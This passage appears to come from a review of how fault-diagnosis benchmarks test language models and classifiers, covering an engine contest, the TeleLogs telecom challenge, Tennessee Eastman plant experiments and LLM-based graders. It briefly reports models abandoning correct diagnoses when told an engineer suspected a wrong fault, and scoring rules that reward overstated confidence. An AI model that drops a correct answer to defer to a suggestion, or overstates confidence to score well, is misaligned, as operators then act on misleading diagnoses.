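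Four of the six solutions ranked the true fault first in at most about half of the detected cases. Accuracy generally fell as fault sizes moved away from those in the training data, and it fell most for the two sensors whose training errors went in only one direction. The drop could be abrupt. When the intercooler-pressure sensor read 10% high, Solution 6 detected the fault and identified the right sensor almost every time. When the sensor read 15% high, Solution 6 detected the fault every time but never identified the right sensor.

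Solutions 2 and 4 did best. Solution 2 fitted small models to parts of the engine and classified faults by changes in the models' parameters. It named the most faults correctly. Solution 4 detected more faults but named fewer correctly, and when it failed to identify a fault it answered "unknown". Jung and colleagues consider this better than a wrong name, so they measured the rate of "unknown" answers. A workshop's choice between the two solutions would depend on the cost of a wrong repair. Both solutions correctly named roughly two thirds of all faulty readings, or slightly more. However, answering "unknown" for a familiar fault of unfamiliar size is still an error, which an experiment with only new fault types would not reveal.

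### The 2025 rerun and a new driving cycle

Linköping's engine returned in 2025 as one of three test cases in the DX Competition, a revived series of contests on diagnosis. Pill, Jung and colleagues write in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that the 2024 results on training data were generally better than those on hidden data. The organisers had by then released the 2024 test recordings, which became part of the 2025 training data, so they recorded new hidden data from the engine on a different driving cycle, this time for city driving.

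*Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning entry. An autoencoder learned to reconstruct healthy recordings, and readings it reconstructed poorly counted as suspicious. If at least 80% of the readings in the last seven seconds were suspicious, the program declared a fault and kept the alarm on for the rest of the recording. Four small networks then predicted some sensor values from others, and a classifier used the prediction errors to choose among the four faults.

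| Measure | Recordings supplied to entrants | Hidden city driving |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty readings detected | 87% | 100% |
| False alarms | 0% | 52.6% |
| Average probability given to the true fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

On hidden recordings with no fault, the alarm was on 91.3% of the time. The autoencoder had learned what the engine does on one driving cycle and treated healthy city driving as abnormal. The perfect detection rate is therefore less impressive, because an alarm that goes off by mistake stays on and counts as a detection when the real fault arrives. The 0% false-alarm rate was also too optimistic, because Coursey and colleagues had tuned the detector on 16 of the 23 faulty recordings they used to measure it.

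The entry still won, with 71.2% against 60.5% for second place. The organisers' score was the average of the detection rate, the average probability given to the true fault, and 100% minus the false-alarm rate. A program that raised an alarm constantly but named faults as well as this entry would have scored about 55%, and one that never raised an alarm would have scored 33%. A detector can therefore win under this formula even if it raises too many false alarms for most engineers to keep using it.

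The scoring also rewarded overstated confidence. Suppose a program estimates a 60% chance that the manifold sensor is at fault and a 40% chance that the air-flow sensor is. Reporting those figures gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while putting 100% on the manifold sensor gives 0.60. Coursey and colleagues therefore reported their leading fault with 100% confidence.

Coursey and colleagues answered "unknown" only when no fault had a probability above 35%. Four probabilities that add up to one always include one of at least 25%, so the program can reject a case only when the highest is between 25% and 35%. This is also a version of Chow's rule, so it can miss cases far from the training data. The hidden data could not test it because they contained only the three sensor faults, all of which the classifier had trained on. The team suggests testing the design on new fault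 types.

Another test case in the same competition did include new types of fault. It was based on LUMEN, an experimental rocket engine built by the German Aerospace Center. A deliberate fault could destroy the engine, so the organisers used simulation. Entrants received a simulator that can produce 21 known faults, such as a stuck valve, a leak or a blocked turbine inlet. The organisers kept a second simulator, with slightly different physical properties, to stand in for the real engine. They used it to produce the known faults and some undisclosed ones. Entrants were to answer "unknown" if a fault's symptoms differed from those of the known faults.

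The slightly different second simulator makes the test harder in a realistic way, because a program must allow for the mismatch without mistaking it for a new fault. Pill and colleagues explain the design but give no entrants' scores, so the test is not yet evidence of how well anyone can do this.

### TeleLogs and its eight causes

The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge moved from sensors and classifiers to language models, programs that produce text and can explain a diagnosis. Its main dataset was TeleLogs, which Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*. The data simulate a drive test, in which a phone in a moving vehicle records the quality of its connection. Each question gives the phone's measurements and the settings of nearby antennas for a stretch of road where the download speed fell below 600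 megabits per second, and the model must identify the cause.

Every question lists eight possible causes. They include a vehicle speed above 40 kilometres an hour, an antenna tilted too far down, a serving antenna more than a kilometre away, and interference from neighbouring cells (the areas that individual antennas cover). The phone may also have switched cells too often or received too little of the network's capacity. The model is instructed to choose the most likely cause from the list, so TeleLogs tests closed-set diagnosis with multiple-choice questions.

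Sana and colleagues give an example in which the model works through the list. The vehicle was slow, the antenna was close, the phone switched cells only once, it received enough capacity, and the cell identifiers did not clash. The data speed recovered once the phone moved to a neighbouring cell, so the model chose "a neighbouring cell provides higher throughput". That reasoning is sound if the eight causes are the only ones. A hardware fault in the first cell is not on the list, but it could also have reduced the data speed until the phone moved, and the model would probably have given the same answer.

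Before any training on the task, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with three different parameter counts scored between 11% and 19%. Guessing among the eight causes would give 12.5%. Three models built for step-by-step reasoning reached about 29% to 34%. Sana and colleagues then trained the Qwen2.5 models in two stages, first on worked explanations that had ended in the right cause, then by trial and error, with a reward for each answer that matched the label.

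After this training, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 95.9%, and the models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion each scored about 87%. Sana and colleagues also tested them on a version with the causes renumbered and the tables reordered, where they scored 93.2%, 78.0% and 75.9% respectively, so the smaller models had partly relied on superficial features of the questions. The reordered version still used the same eight causes. Training rewarded only answers that named a listed cause, so a model could not have earned a reward by answering "none of these".

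High scores on TeleLogs may therefore come from learning this particular list. GSMA's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability* (2025), a press release from the mobile operators' association, quotes an AT&T executive as saying that the company's tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the task. Those were among the strongest general models of 2025. The small model is unlikely to understand networks better than they did, but it had learned the task's format and causes.

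### The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge

The challenge was meant to test more than this. GSMA announced it on 25 November 2025 with several standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union. One of the three categories was "Generalisation to New Faults", and Zindi asked in its description whether a tuned model could "detect and explain unseen network failures". Submissions were open from 28 November 2025 to 1 February 2026.

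Teams competed in three tracks, each with a prescribed model: Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The smallest is meant for modest computers near the antennas. Teams submitted four answers to every question and earned the share that were correct, and their score was the average across all questions.

Zindi announced the winners on 18 February 2026 in a forum post by meganomaly (2026), *Evaluation Complete*, and an organiser added the scores in the discussion below it. The organisers had first rerun the submitted models on the public questions to reproduce their leaderboard scores. Then, as many participants had suggested, they tested the models on a private dataset they had never used on the platform. They based the final ranking on both results.

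| Model | Team | Place | Reproduced public score | Private dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Greenpark | Winner | 90.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Netis | Runner-up | 89.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | islab_snu | Winner | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tele-LLM | Runner-up | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gopher | Winner | 79.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TD | Runner-up | 89.6% | 12.0% |

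Every team scored at least 36 points lower on the private test than on the public one, and the average fell from 89% to 35%. Public scores predicted private scores poorly, and in both of the smaller tracks the team with the lower public score won. The best private score came from a model with 7 billion parameters, ahead of two with 32 billion. TD's model had the largest drop, from 89.6% to 12.0%, which is about what random guessing among eight causes would score.

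The table covers only six teams, and some strong ones are missing. Several top-ranked teams did not submit a complete set of model, code and report, and the organisers could not reproduce some of the other scores.

A forum participant described gopher's winning entry in the smallest track as an XGBoost classifier that found the cause and a Qwen model that only wrote the explanation, and asked why it had won. The organiser replied that they had expected teams to use the Qwen models for the full diagnosis. But the other entries either did not reproduce their high scores or did not generalise, while the "relatively simple solution" had done fairly well on several datasets. The organisers had known that small models generalise poorly and had hoped for a breakthrough.

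Simple classifiers suit TeleLogs because a program can check several of its causes directly, such as whether the vehicle exceeded 40 kilometres an hour or the antenna was more than a kilometre away. In University of Minnesota's *UMN Students Earn First Place in Global AI Telco Troubleshooting Competition* (2026), one member of the winning team attributed poor results on new data to overfitting, which means learning the details of the training data too closely. The team's own solution had not scored highly on the public data, and its members were surprised to win. But 20.5% is a low score, and a classifier trained on eight causes cannot name a ninth, so gopher's advantage probably did not come from an ability to diagnose unlisted causes.

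### Why the private scores are hard to interpret

Unknown faults may not explain the whole fall from 89% to 35%, because the private data differed from the public data in several ways. Zindi had said beforehand that the private dataset would include faults whose data had a different structure from TeleLogs, as well as general knowledge questions to check that a model had not forgotten other things during its training. The organiser's forum post gives one private score per team, without separating the kinds of question.

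Models with very different abilities could get the same total score. Suppose half of the private questions were general knowledge. A model that got 80% of those right and 15% of the fault questions would score 47.5%, almost exactly Greenpark's result. A model that got 47.5% of each would score the same but would be fairly capable on new faults, where the first model would be nearly useless.

Data with a different structure may also come from the same causes. A model may fail to read a table that lists the same measurements under new headings, even though the fault is one of the original eight. Even a cause absent from the training data would count as known if the new questions still supplied a list of causes that included it. The model would then have to match symptoms to a description, but it would never have to reject the list or propose a cause of its own.

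The organiser gave no private scores for the untuned Qwen models, so it is unclear whether months of tuning on TeleLogs improved diagnosis elsewhere, had no effect or made it worse. Sana and colleagues measured 33.8% for the untuned Qwen3-32B on TeleLogs, but the private questions may have been harder or easier, so that score may not be a fair baseline.

The six teams scored around 90% on a fixed set of causes in a fixed format, but none of them matched that accuracy on a broader set of questions. An operator who chose a model by its public score would have expected far too much of it, and in two of the three tracks would have picked the worse of the two finalists.

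### The 2026 follow-up

Zindi's *Telco Troubleshooting Agentic Challenge by ITU* (2026) describes a second contest that the organisers ran in the spring of 2026. Entrants built agents, programs in which a language model can call tools and decide what to check next. All had to use the same base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they could tune. In the final phase, answers that took more than five minutes lost part of their score, and those that took more than 15 minutes scored zero.

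One track covered wireless networks, with 2,000 training questions and 500 new questions for the final. An answer could name several causes, and the score was the number of causes that appeared in both the answer and the solution, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the true causes were 3 and 7, the answer "3" would earn a half and "3 and 5" would earn a third. This format allows for combined faults, which TeleLogs did not, but the answers are still codes for predefined options.

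The other track, on data network routers and switches, used open-ended questions about equipment from three manufacturers. An agent could query the simulated devices through their usual commands. This comes closer to testing whether a program can work out a cause without a list. But an answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected one, and the second-phase questions came from the same distribution as the practice questions. An agent could therefore do well by learning which kinds of answer to expect. The contest closed on 18 May, and the organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 3 June. Zindi's description gives no final scores and does not mention a separate set of new fault types like the one promised in the first challenge.

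## Controlled experiments: language models with and without a list of causes

The telecom challenge's private test changed several things at once, so its scores cannot show how much a language model depends on its list of causes. A paired experiment can measure this by changing only the prompt and keeping the plant, model and measurements the same. A listed prompt supplies the possible causes, and an open prompt leaves the model to propose its own. Khan and colleagues ran such an experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process with their program FaultExplainer, which uses a conventional alarm to detect a fault and a language model to explain it.

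### From an alarm to three causes

FaultExplainer learns what healthy operation looks like through principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds variables which rise and fall together and combines them into a smaller number of components. Khan and colleagues kept enough components to cover 90% of the variation in fault-free data. For each new reading, the program works out how far the plant has moved along each component, $t_i$, and compares this with the component's usual variance, $\lambda_i$:

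$$T^2 = \sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

If one component with a variance of 4 moves by 3, and another with a variance of 0.5 moves by 2, they add 2.25 and 8 to the total. The smaller movement adds more because that component varies less in a healthy plant.

The alarm goes off when six readings in a row exceed a limit that only 1% of healthy readings should exceed. Khan and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at one in a trillion, which is 1% to the sixth power. The real rate is probably much higher, because successive readings are rarely independent.

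The program then divides $T^2$ among the measured variables. The share of variable $j$ is $x_j \sum_i t_i\, p_{ji} / \lambda_i$, where $x_j$ is its standardised reading and $p_{ji}$ is its weight in component $i$. FaultExplainer picks the six variables with the largest shares and calculates the percentage by which each has moved from its normal average.

The language model receives these six changes and a description of the plant, which covers what each stream carries and which variables the control system can adjust. The listed prompt adds the 15 causes that Downs and Vogel published. With either prompt, the model must propose three causes and explain how they would produce the six changes. It receives no data on the other 47 variables or on how the six changed over time, so a sudden step in a temperature can look the same as a random fluctuation.

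The alarm missed four of the 15 faults, which left 11 for the language models. Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, the second of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Listed prompt | Open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| o1-preview | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the models can reason beyond a fixed list of faults. The explanations give some support for this conclusion but also some reasons to doubt it.

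### Two faults explained and two explained away

In Fault 7, the supply of gas C loses pressure. The flow of the combined A and C feed fell by 8.9%, although the control system had raised its setting for that feed by 13.1%. The pressures in the reactor, separator and stripper each fell by 3% to 4%. Lower flow despite a higher setting points to a supply problem, and both models picked the right cause from the list. Under the open prompt, o1-preview suggested a partial blockage in the A and C feed line, a faulty control valve on it, or a leak in the reactor system. A blocked line would also deliver less gas through a wider valve, so these readings can't distinguish a blockage from a loss of supply pressure, but the answer would still lead an engineer to the right pipe.

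Fault 2 changes the amount of B in the same feed. B takes no part in the reactions, so it circulates until it leaves through the purge valve. The flow through the purge rose by 21%, and the concentration of B rose by 5.6% in the purged gas and 4.2% in the reactor's feed. Without a list of causes, o1-preview correctly proposed that extra B was entering the plant, probably in the stream that carries A, B and C. It also proposed that the control system had opened the purge to remove the extra B, and it explained a 31% rise in the setting for the A feed as compensation for the diluted reactants.

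GPT-4o's leading explanation for Fault 2 was a higher reactor pressure or flow rate, which would carry more B into the reactor. Khan and colleagues point out that this makes no sense as a cause, because the extra B entering the reactor is one of the changes that need explaining. GPT-4o's third suggestion, a change in the feed's composition or quality, was closer to the actual cause.

Both models failed on Fault 10, a random variation in the temperature of the C feed, even with the list of causes. The A feed had risen by 44%, and the stripper was 2.5% hotter and using 10% more steam. GPT-4o diagnosed a loss of the A feed and explained the rise as the control system making up for a "perceived loss". If the supply of A had failed, the measured flow should have dropped. o1-preview diagnosed a slow decline in the reactions, perhaps from an ageing catalyst, which would require more A, and more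 steam to purify the product. This diagnosis was also wrong, although it is chemically reasonable and accounts for all six changes.

Khan and colleagues put part of the blame on PCA, which they think picked variables with no direct connection to the cause. This is only partly convincing, because the C feed enters through the stripper in the plant that Downs and Vogel describe, and three of the six variables concern the stripper's temperature and steam. Those three variables probably contained a clue to the cause that neither model used.

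Fault 13 is a slow drift in the speed of the reactions. The pressures had risen by almost 2%, and the concentration of D in the purged gas had fallen by 18%. Under the open prompt, both models attributed the fault to a shortage of D in the feed. o1-preview's other two suggestions were a blockage in the D feed line and a controller that was cutting the D feed, so all three of its answers involved too little D being fed. Checking the flow meter on the D feed would have tested this explanation, but FaultExplainer does not let the model request another reading.

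In all four cases, o1-preview stated that its leading explanation accounted for all six changes, but only two of the explanations were right. An operator therefore can't use the number of changes explained to tell right explanations from wrong ones. A model that is good at explaining six changes will usually find an explanation for them, whether or not the true cause is on the list.

### What 7, 8 and 9 out of 11 are worth

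Six percentages are not enough to distinguish a step from a fluctuation, so when the prompt listed the causes, Khan and colleagues also accepted faults with similar symptoms. For a fluctuation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water (Fault 11), they also accepted a step in the same temperature (Fault 4) or a sticking cooling valve (Fault 14). They counted an answer as correct if any of its three suggestions matched.

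This rule makes guessing fairly successful. There are 455 ways to pick three faults from 15. If three answers are acceptable, 235 of those picks contain at least one of them, so a random pick succeeds 52% of the time.

| Acceptable answers | Faults | Chance that three random picks include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 10, 13 | 20% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 5, 8, 11, 12, 14 | 52% |

Random picks would score about 4.1 on average across the 11 faults. They would reach GPT-4o's score of 7 about 6% of the time and o1-preview's 9 about 0.2% of the time. o1-preview clearly did better than guessing, but the evidence that GPT-4o did is weak.

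A program that ignored the data could match GPT-4o's score of 7 out of 11 by always answering with Faults 4, 5 and 8, because those three cover every group of similar faults. GPT-4o also came close to giving a fixed set of answers. Its three answers included Fault 6, the loss of the A feed, all 11 times and Fault 4 nine times. Without the credit for similar faults, GPT-4o would have scored 3 and o1-preview 6, compared with 2.2 for random picks.

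A technician would also prefer to check fewer than three suggestions. If the suggestions are listed in ranked order, GPT-4o put an acceptable fault first in four of the 11 cases and o1-preview in five.

The open answers had no numbers to match, so Khan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was related to the true cause. They give no rule for how close it had to be, but they did not credit GPT-4o for suggesting a "reactor malfunction" in Fault 13, which changes the reactions inside the reactor. A related answer can still be vague. Someone who always suggested a change in feed composition, an interrupted feed and a cooling problem would have named something related to nine of the 11 causes, more than either model did. The two exceptions are Faults 10 and 13, which neither model got right.

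GPT-4o did tend to give answers of this kind. It suggested a change or imbalance in feed composition for six faults, of which only Fault 2 was a composition fault. o1-preview gave more specific answers, which were more useful and easier to prove wrong. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water fluctuated, o1-preview suggested a blocked cooling-water valve, so a technician would have checked the right system but found nothing wrong with the valve. When the temperature of the condenser's cooling water fluctuated in the same way, none of its three suggestions involved cooling.

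The scores for the two prompts are hard to compare because the rule for a correct answer changed along with the prompt. Without the list, GPT-4o got one more fault right and o1-preview got one fewer. Even under identical rules, a difference of one fault in 11 could easily come from chance.

### Whether the faults were new to the models

Khan and colleagues left the list of causes out of the open prompt to imitate a fault that nobody has met before. But descriptions of the faults they tested have been in print since 1993, and the plant is a standard test case, so a general language model has very probably trained on those descriptions. Faults in the training data count as known, so the open prompt probably tested known faults.

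However, the answers o1-preview gave without the list don't look like recitation. It suggested a faulty compressor recycle valve for Fault 6 and a leak in the reactor system for Fault 7, and neither is on the published list. If it had been recalling the list, it should also have named the drift in reaction speed for Fault 13, as it did when given the list.

The explanation of Fault 2 is better evidence of reasoning than the total score. It follows from the six changes and the plant description, so a model could reach it without having read about the fault. One good explanation doesn't show how often models can do this. A fairer test would use a fault newly added to the simulator, such as a leak at a joint that no published version of the plant includes.

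### Current models with a list of six

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and o1-preview. In October 2026, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven recent ones on the same simulated plant, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 150 test runs were divided equally among six classes: healthy operation and Faults 1, 4, 6, 13 and 15. FaultExplainer's alarm had missed Faults 4 and 15, among others. The models received a numerical summary of all 52 variables, including their trends, which is far more information than FaultExplainer supplies. The prompt defined the six classes, and the model had to choose exactly one.

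| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.7% |
| Seven language models unaided, average | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the classifier's answer, average | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between model and classifier | 92.8% |

The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, trained on 300 labelled runs. It scored 83.3%, almost 19 points above the average language model. Claude Opus 5.5 got the same score without training on any of those runs, which is an advantage for a plant that has few recordings of faults.

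Showing the models the classifier's answer helped them, but on average they would have done better to copy it. If each model's answer to each run counts as one case, only the classifier was right in 295 cases, and the models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of them. Only the language model was right in 99 cases, and it gave up its correct answer in 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a right answer, but it also never accepted the classifier's correction in the 15 cases where it needed one.

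Kim tried several remedies. Instructing the models to weigh the two sources against the evidence left the average at 76.1%. Adding a reminder of each model's own earlier diagnosis lowered it to 72.2%, because the models then stuck to their mistakes more often. Kim also tested four of the models with more reasoning effort, which raised their unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but their accuracy with the classifier's help by only 2.2 points. That smaller gain could be due to chance.

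Two features of the design probably widened the gap between the models and a perfect choice. Kim chose the classifier partly because it disagreed with the language models often enough to study the disagreements. The prompt also described the classifier's answer as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to discount it.

The study used only listed faults and offered no "none of these" option, so it measures how well language models interpret plant data when the right answer is on the list. Its results are not directly comparable with those of FaultExplainer, which allowed three answers and gave credit for similar faults. But a model that picks the right one of six described causes less than two thirds of the time would probably not do better if it had to propose a cause without a list. A wrong diagnosis made without a list may therefore come from misinterpreting the measurements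 rather than from failing to consider the right cause.

Kim also tested the models on the Case Western bearings with prompts saying that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a particular fault, which was the wrong one. Kim asked each question twice without this suggestion, to account for answers that change on their own. After the suggestion, the models dropped a correct diagnosis about 34% of the time when they had a general summary of the vibration, and about 10% of the time when the summary also gave the frequencies that each kind of damage produces. This matters for unlisted faults because the people around a machine will usually suspect a familiar fault first.

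### Agents that keep to a catalogue

Several plant agents built in 2026 could in principle propose any cause, but their designers restrict them to a list. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes an agent that supervises a simulated reactor and distillation column. When a PCA alarm confirms a fault, a language model ranks the likely causes, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks that an operator could make. The model may name only causes in the fault catalogue, because the agent uses the diagnosis to look up a response. If it diagnoses a failed reflux pump, for example, it can find the standby pump and the command that starts it.

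The agent works well on the faults it was built for. Without it, 18 of 20 test scenarios ended in a plant shutdown. The agent reduced this to between five and eight with three of the four language models tested, when each proposed action was checked. The scenarios used only faults from the simulator's own library of 18, so the results give little evidence of how the agent would handle a fault outside that library.

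One of the checks may also be weakest when the cause is unlisted. It simulates each proposed action for 30 minutes on a copy of the plant and favors those that restore normal operation. In the experiment, the copy is exact and includes the active fault. In a real plant, engineers could not have put an unlisted fault into the copy, so the simulation would test the action on a plant with a different problem.

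In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave language models similar authority over a revised version of the Tennessee Eastman plant. At each decision, the model chose one diagnosis from a closed list of 12 and one action. Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise. The main model, Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, kept the plant running in all 39 runs. Its diagnostic accuracy depends on which of its diagnoses is scored.

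| Diagnosis that counts | Correct runs out of 39 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The first one | 10 | 26% |
| The last one | 26 | 67% |
| Any one during the run | 33 | 85% |
| A correct one that the model then kept | 22 | 56% |

Alhazmi considers it too generous to give credit when any one of several diagnoses is correct. FaultExplainer's three suggestions have the same weakness, because an operator has to act before knowing which diagnosis is right.

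Wrong diagnoses had consequences in a few runs. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 once blamed a sticking valve for a change in feed composition and turned on the right control loop late, and the plant shut down after 11.6 hours. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a composition fault correctly, but half an hour later it switched to a loss of feed that had not happened and made adjustments that led to a shutdown. Alhazmi proposes that a model should keep a verified diagnosis unless new physical evidence contradicts it, which would have helped in the second case. When the fault is unlisted, every diagnosis on the list is wrong, so the rule depends on the verification and later checks against the measurements to catch the error.

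A plant can also avoid a shutdown without a correct diagnosis. A table of nine alarm rules gave the right final diagnosis in only three of the 39 runs, yet the plant never shut down. A general response, such as turning on the control loops that cut production as pressure nears its limit, worked for most of the disturbances. Such a response could also help with unlisted faults because it does not depend on identifying the cause. However, it leaves the cause in place, and with the rules the plant produced about 14% less than with its full conventional control system.

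*Agentic4PDM* compares a recording with the most similar example of each known class, and a language model then requests further measurements to choose between the classes. A separate program checks the evidence and marks the diagnosis as admitted or not admitted, but the system always reports a known class. A "not admitted" mark gives the operator a warning similar to a rejection. It doesn't show that the fault is unknown, because weak evidence for an ordinary fault could also fail the check.

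Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, use the language model mainly to report the results of classifiers. It runs a classifier trained on 21 Tennessee Eastman faults and reports the answer if the top probability is at least 95%. Below that, it runs a group of classifiers and lists alternatives. In one example, it named Fault 15 with a probability of about 30% and listed Faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. This handles cases where known faults are hard to tell apart. But an unknown fault can get a probability above 95%, as the washing machine's blocked wall pipe did, and the operator would then receive a short, confident report about the wrong fault.

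A "zero-shot" method can also rely on a list of causes. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2025) diagnoses faults in a test facility that pumps water, oil and air, after training on 500 samples of normal operation and no fault data. A program turns each unusual signal into a short description, such as a pressure that falls below its normal value, and a language model compares these descriptions with written accounts of the known faults. The faults are therefore already known, as in the attribute-based method described earlier. On 13 test cases, accuracy ranged from 23% for two models without special training in reasoning to 77% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Guessing among the five faults would give 20%.

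DeepSeek-R1's best explanation resembles diagnosis by elimination. The water flow had dropped to zero while its valve opened further, which fitted a blocked water line. The model ruled out a blocked air line because the air flow had gone up, and a blocked separator because the outflow had risen. A program that tests each listed fault this way could reject the whole list and give its reasons. However, the model noted that testing one remaining fault required data from another pressure sensor, then answered without requesting it, although the system allowed it to.

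Li and Zhao also left out a sixth fault, a leak at the bottom of the vertical pipe. The facility imitates the leak by opening a bypass, so some signals do not behave as they would in a real leak. This is a sensible reason to exclude it from a test of known faults. But leaving it out also removed the only case where the measurements disagreed with the written description, and a new kind of fault would cause the same difficulty.

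### Grading an open answer

When a model chooses from a list of causes, a program can grade the answer by checking its number. An open diagnosis needs a judge to decide, for example, whether "inefficient heat removal in the separator" is close enough to the actual fault, a fluctuating temperature in the condenser's cooling water. Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use another language model.

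A judge model's job is simplest when it receives the true answer, as in Liang and Sin's study. The judge gives 1 point if the report names the true fault as the main fault, 0.5 if the report mentions it as an alternative, and 0 otherwise. It also rates the report's quality from 1 to 5. The report that named Fault 15 got 0.5 for accuracy, because it mentioned the true fault only as an alternative, and 5 for quality, because it was clear and open about its uncertainty. A reader who saw only the quality score would not know that the main diagnosis was wrong.

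Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, removed all the answer options, not just the correct one, from 100 questions about faults in 5G networks. Three small models then wrote a two-line explanation and a one-line answer to each question. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models graded each answer as correct or incorrect. Sengupta and colleagues gave these judges more freedom, providing the reference answer but telling them to rely mainly on their own knowledge and use the reference only as a guide.

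The small models scored between 90% and 98%, while untuned models from 2025 scored 34% or less on TeleLogs, even though TeleLogs questions list the possible causes. But TeleLogs supplies tables of measurements, and these questions describe a fault in words. A good description may already contain much of the diagnosis.

Sengupta and colleagues checked the judges by measuring how often they agreed with one another. Agreement on the fault questions averaged between 90% and 98%. But when almost every answer passes, judges agree often even if they pass and fail answers at random. For example, two judges who each pass 95% of answers at random would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of them. The table compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from random grading at about the same pass rates.

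| Model graded | Average score | Agreement between judges | Agreement from random grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | about 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 95.3% | about 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.3% | 98.0% | about 97% |

The judges did better than random, but only by about a point for the highest-scoring model. Their agreement is more informative on a second set of 100 questions, about technical standards, where the models scored between 47% and 56%. Random grading would give about 50% agreement there, but the judges agreed about 95% of the time.

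The result can also depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's fault diagnoses, while both Gemini judges passed about 94%. The two Gemini models agreed 98% of the time on these answers, perhaps because they come from the same developer and share much of their training. Counting them as two independent judgments would therefore overstate the evidence.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. Two models may share a mistaken belief about a network and accept the same wrong answer, particularly if they rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference. This is probably most likely for rare faults, where a familiar cause sounds more plausible than the true one. An expert could measure how often this happens by grading a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

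In *Physics and Data Collaborative Root Cause Analysis*, a 2024 conference paper, Huang, Shah and colleagues had a neural network pick out suspect sensors for a Tennessee Eastman fault, then asked several language models to rank the sensors most likely to lie behind it. They found that a judge model could miss the right ranking even when one of the models had proposed it. They replaced the judge with rounds of voting in which a model could not vote for its own ranking unless another model had reached the same one. This guards against models favouring their own answers, but the vote can still go wrong if most of them make the same error.

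## Controlled experiments: the right answer removed from the options

An experimenter can remove the true cause of a case from the list of options and give the case to a person or a language model without any retraining. The right response is then "none of these", which a program can grade without a judge. Psychologists did something close to this with a car fault in the 1970s, and the best-controlled tests of language models come from medicine.

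### A car that will not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays had each kind of cause. The students worked from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

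The last row of the table gives the share that "all other problems" should have received, which is the full-tree group's share for that category plus its shares for the missing branches.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | cut |
| Starting system | 19.5% | cut | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | cut |
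| Ignition system | 14.4% | cut | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | cut |
| Mischief | 5.1% | cut | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if students had allowed for the cuts | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

With the first short tree, 39 percentage points should have moved to "all other problems", but only about 6 did. With the second, 53 should have moved and 15 did. People assigned the rest to the branches still shown, which raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

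Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5%, when they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. By their figures, the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" compared with the students' 16%, but the groups of mechanics were very small.

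The target figures come from other people's estimates, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that estimates depend on the list, but it does not measure how often cars fail for each reason.

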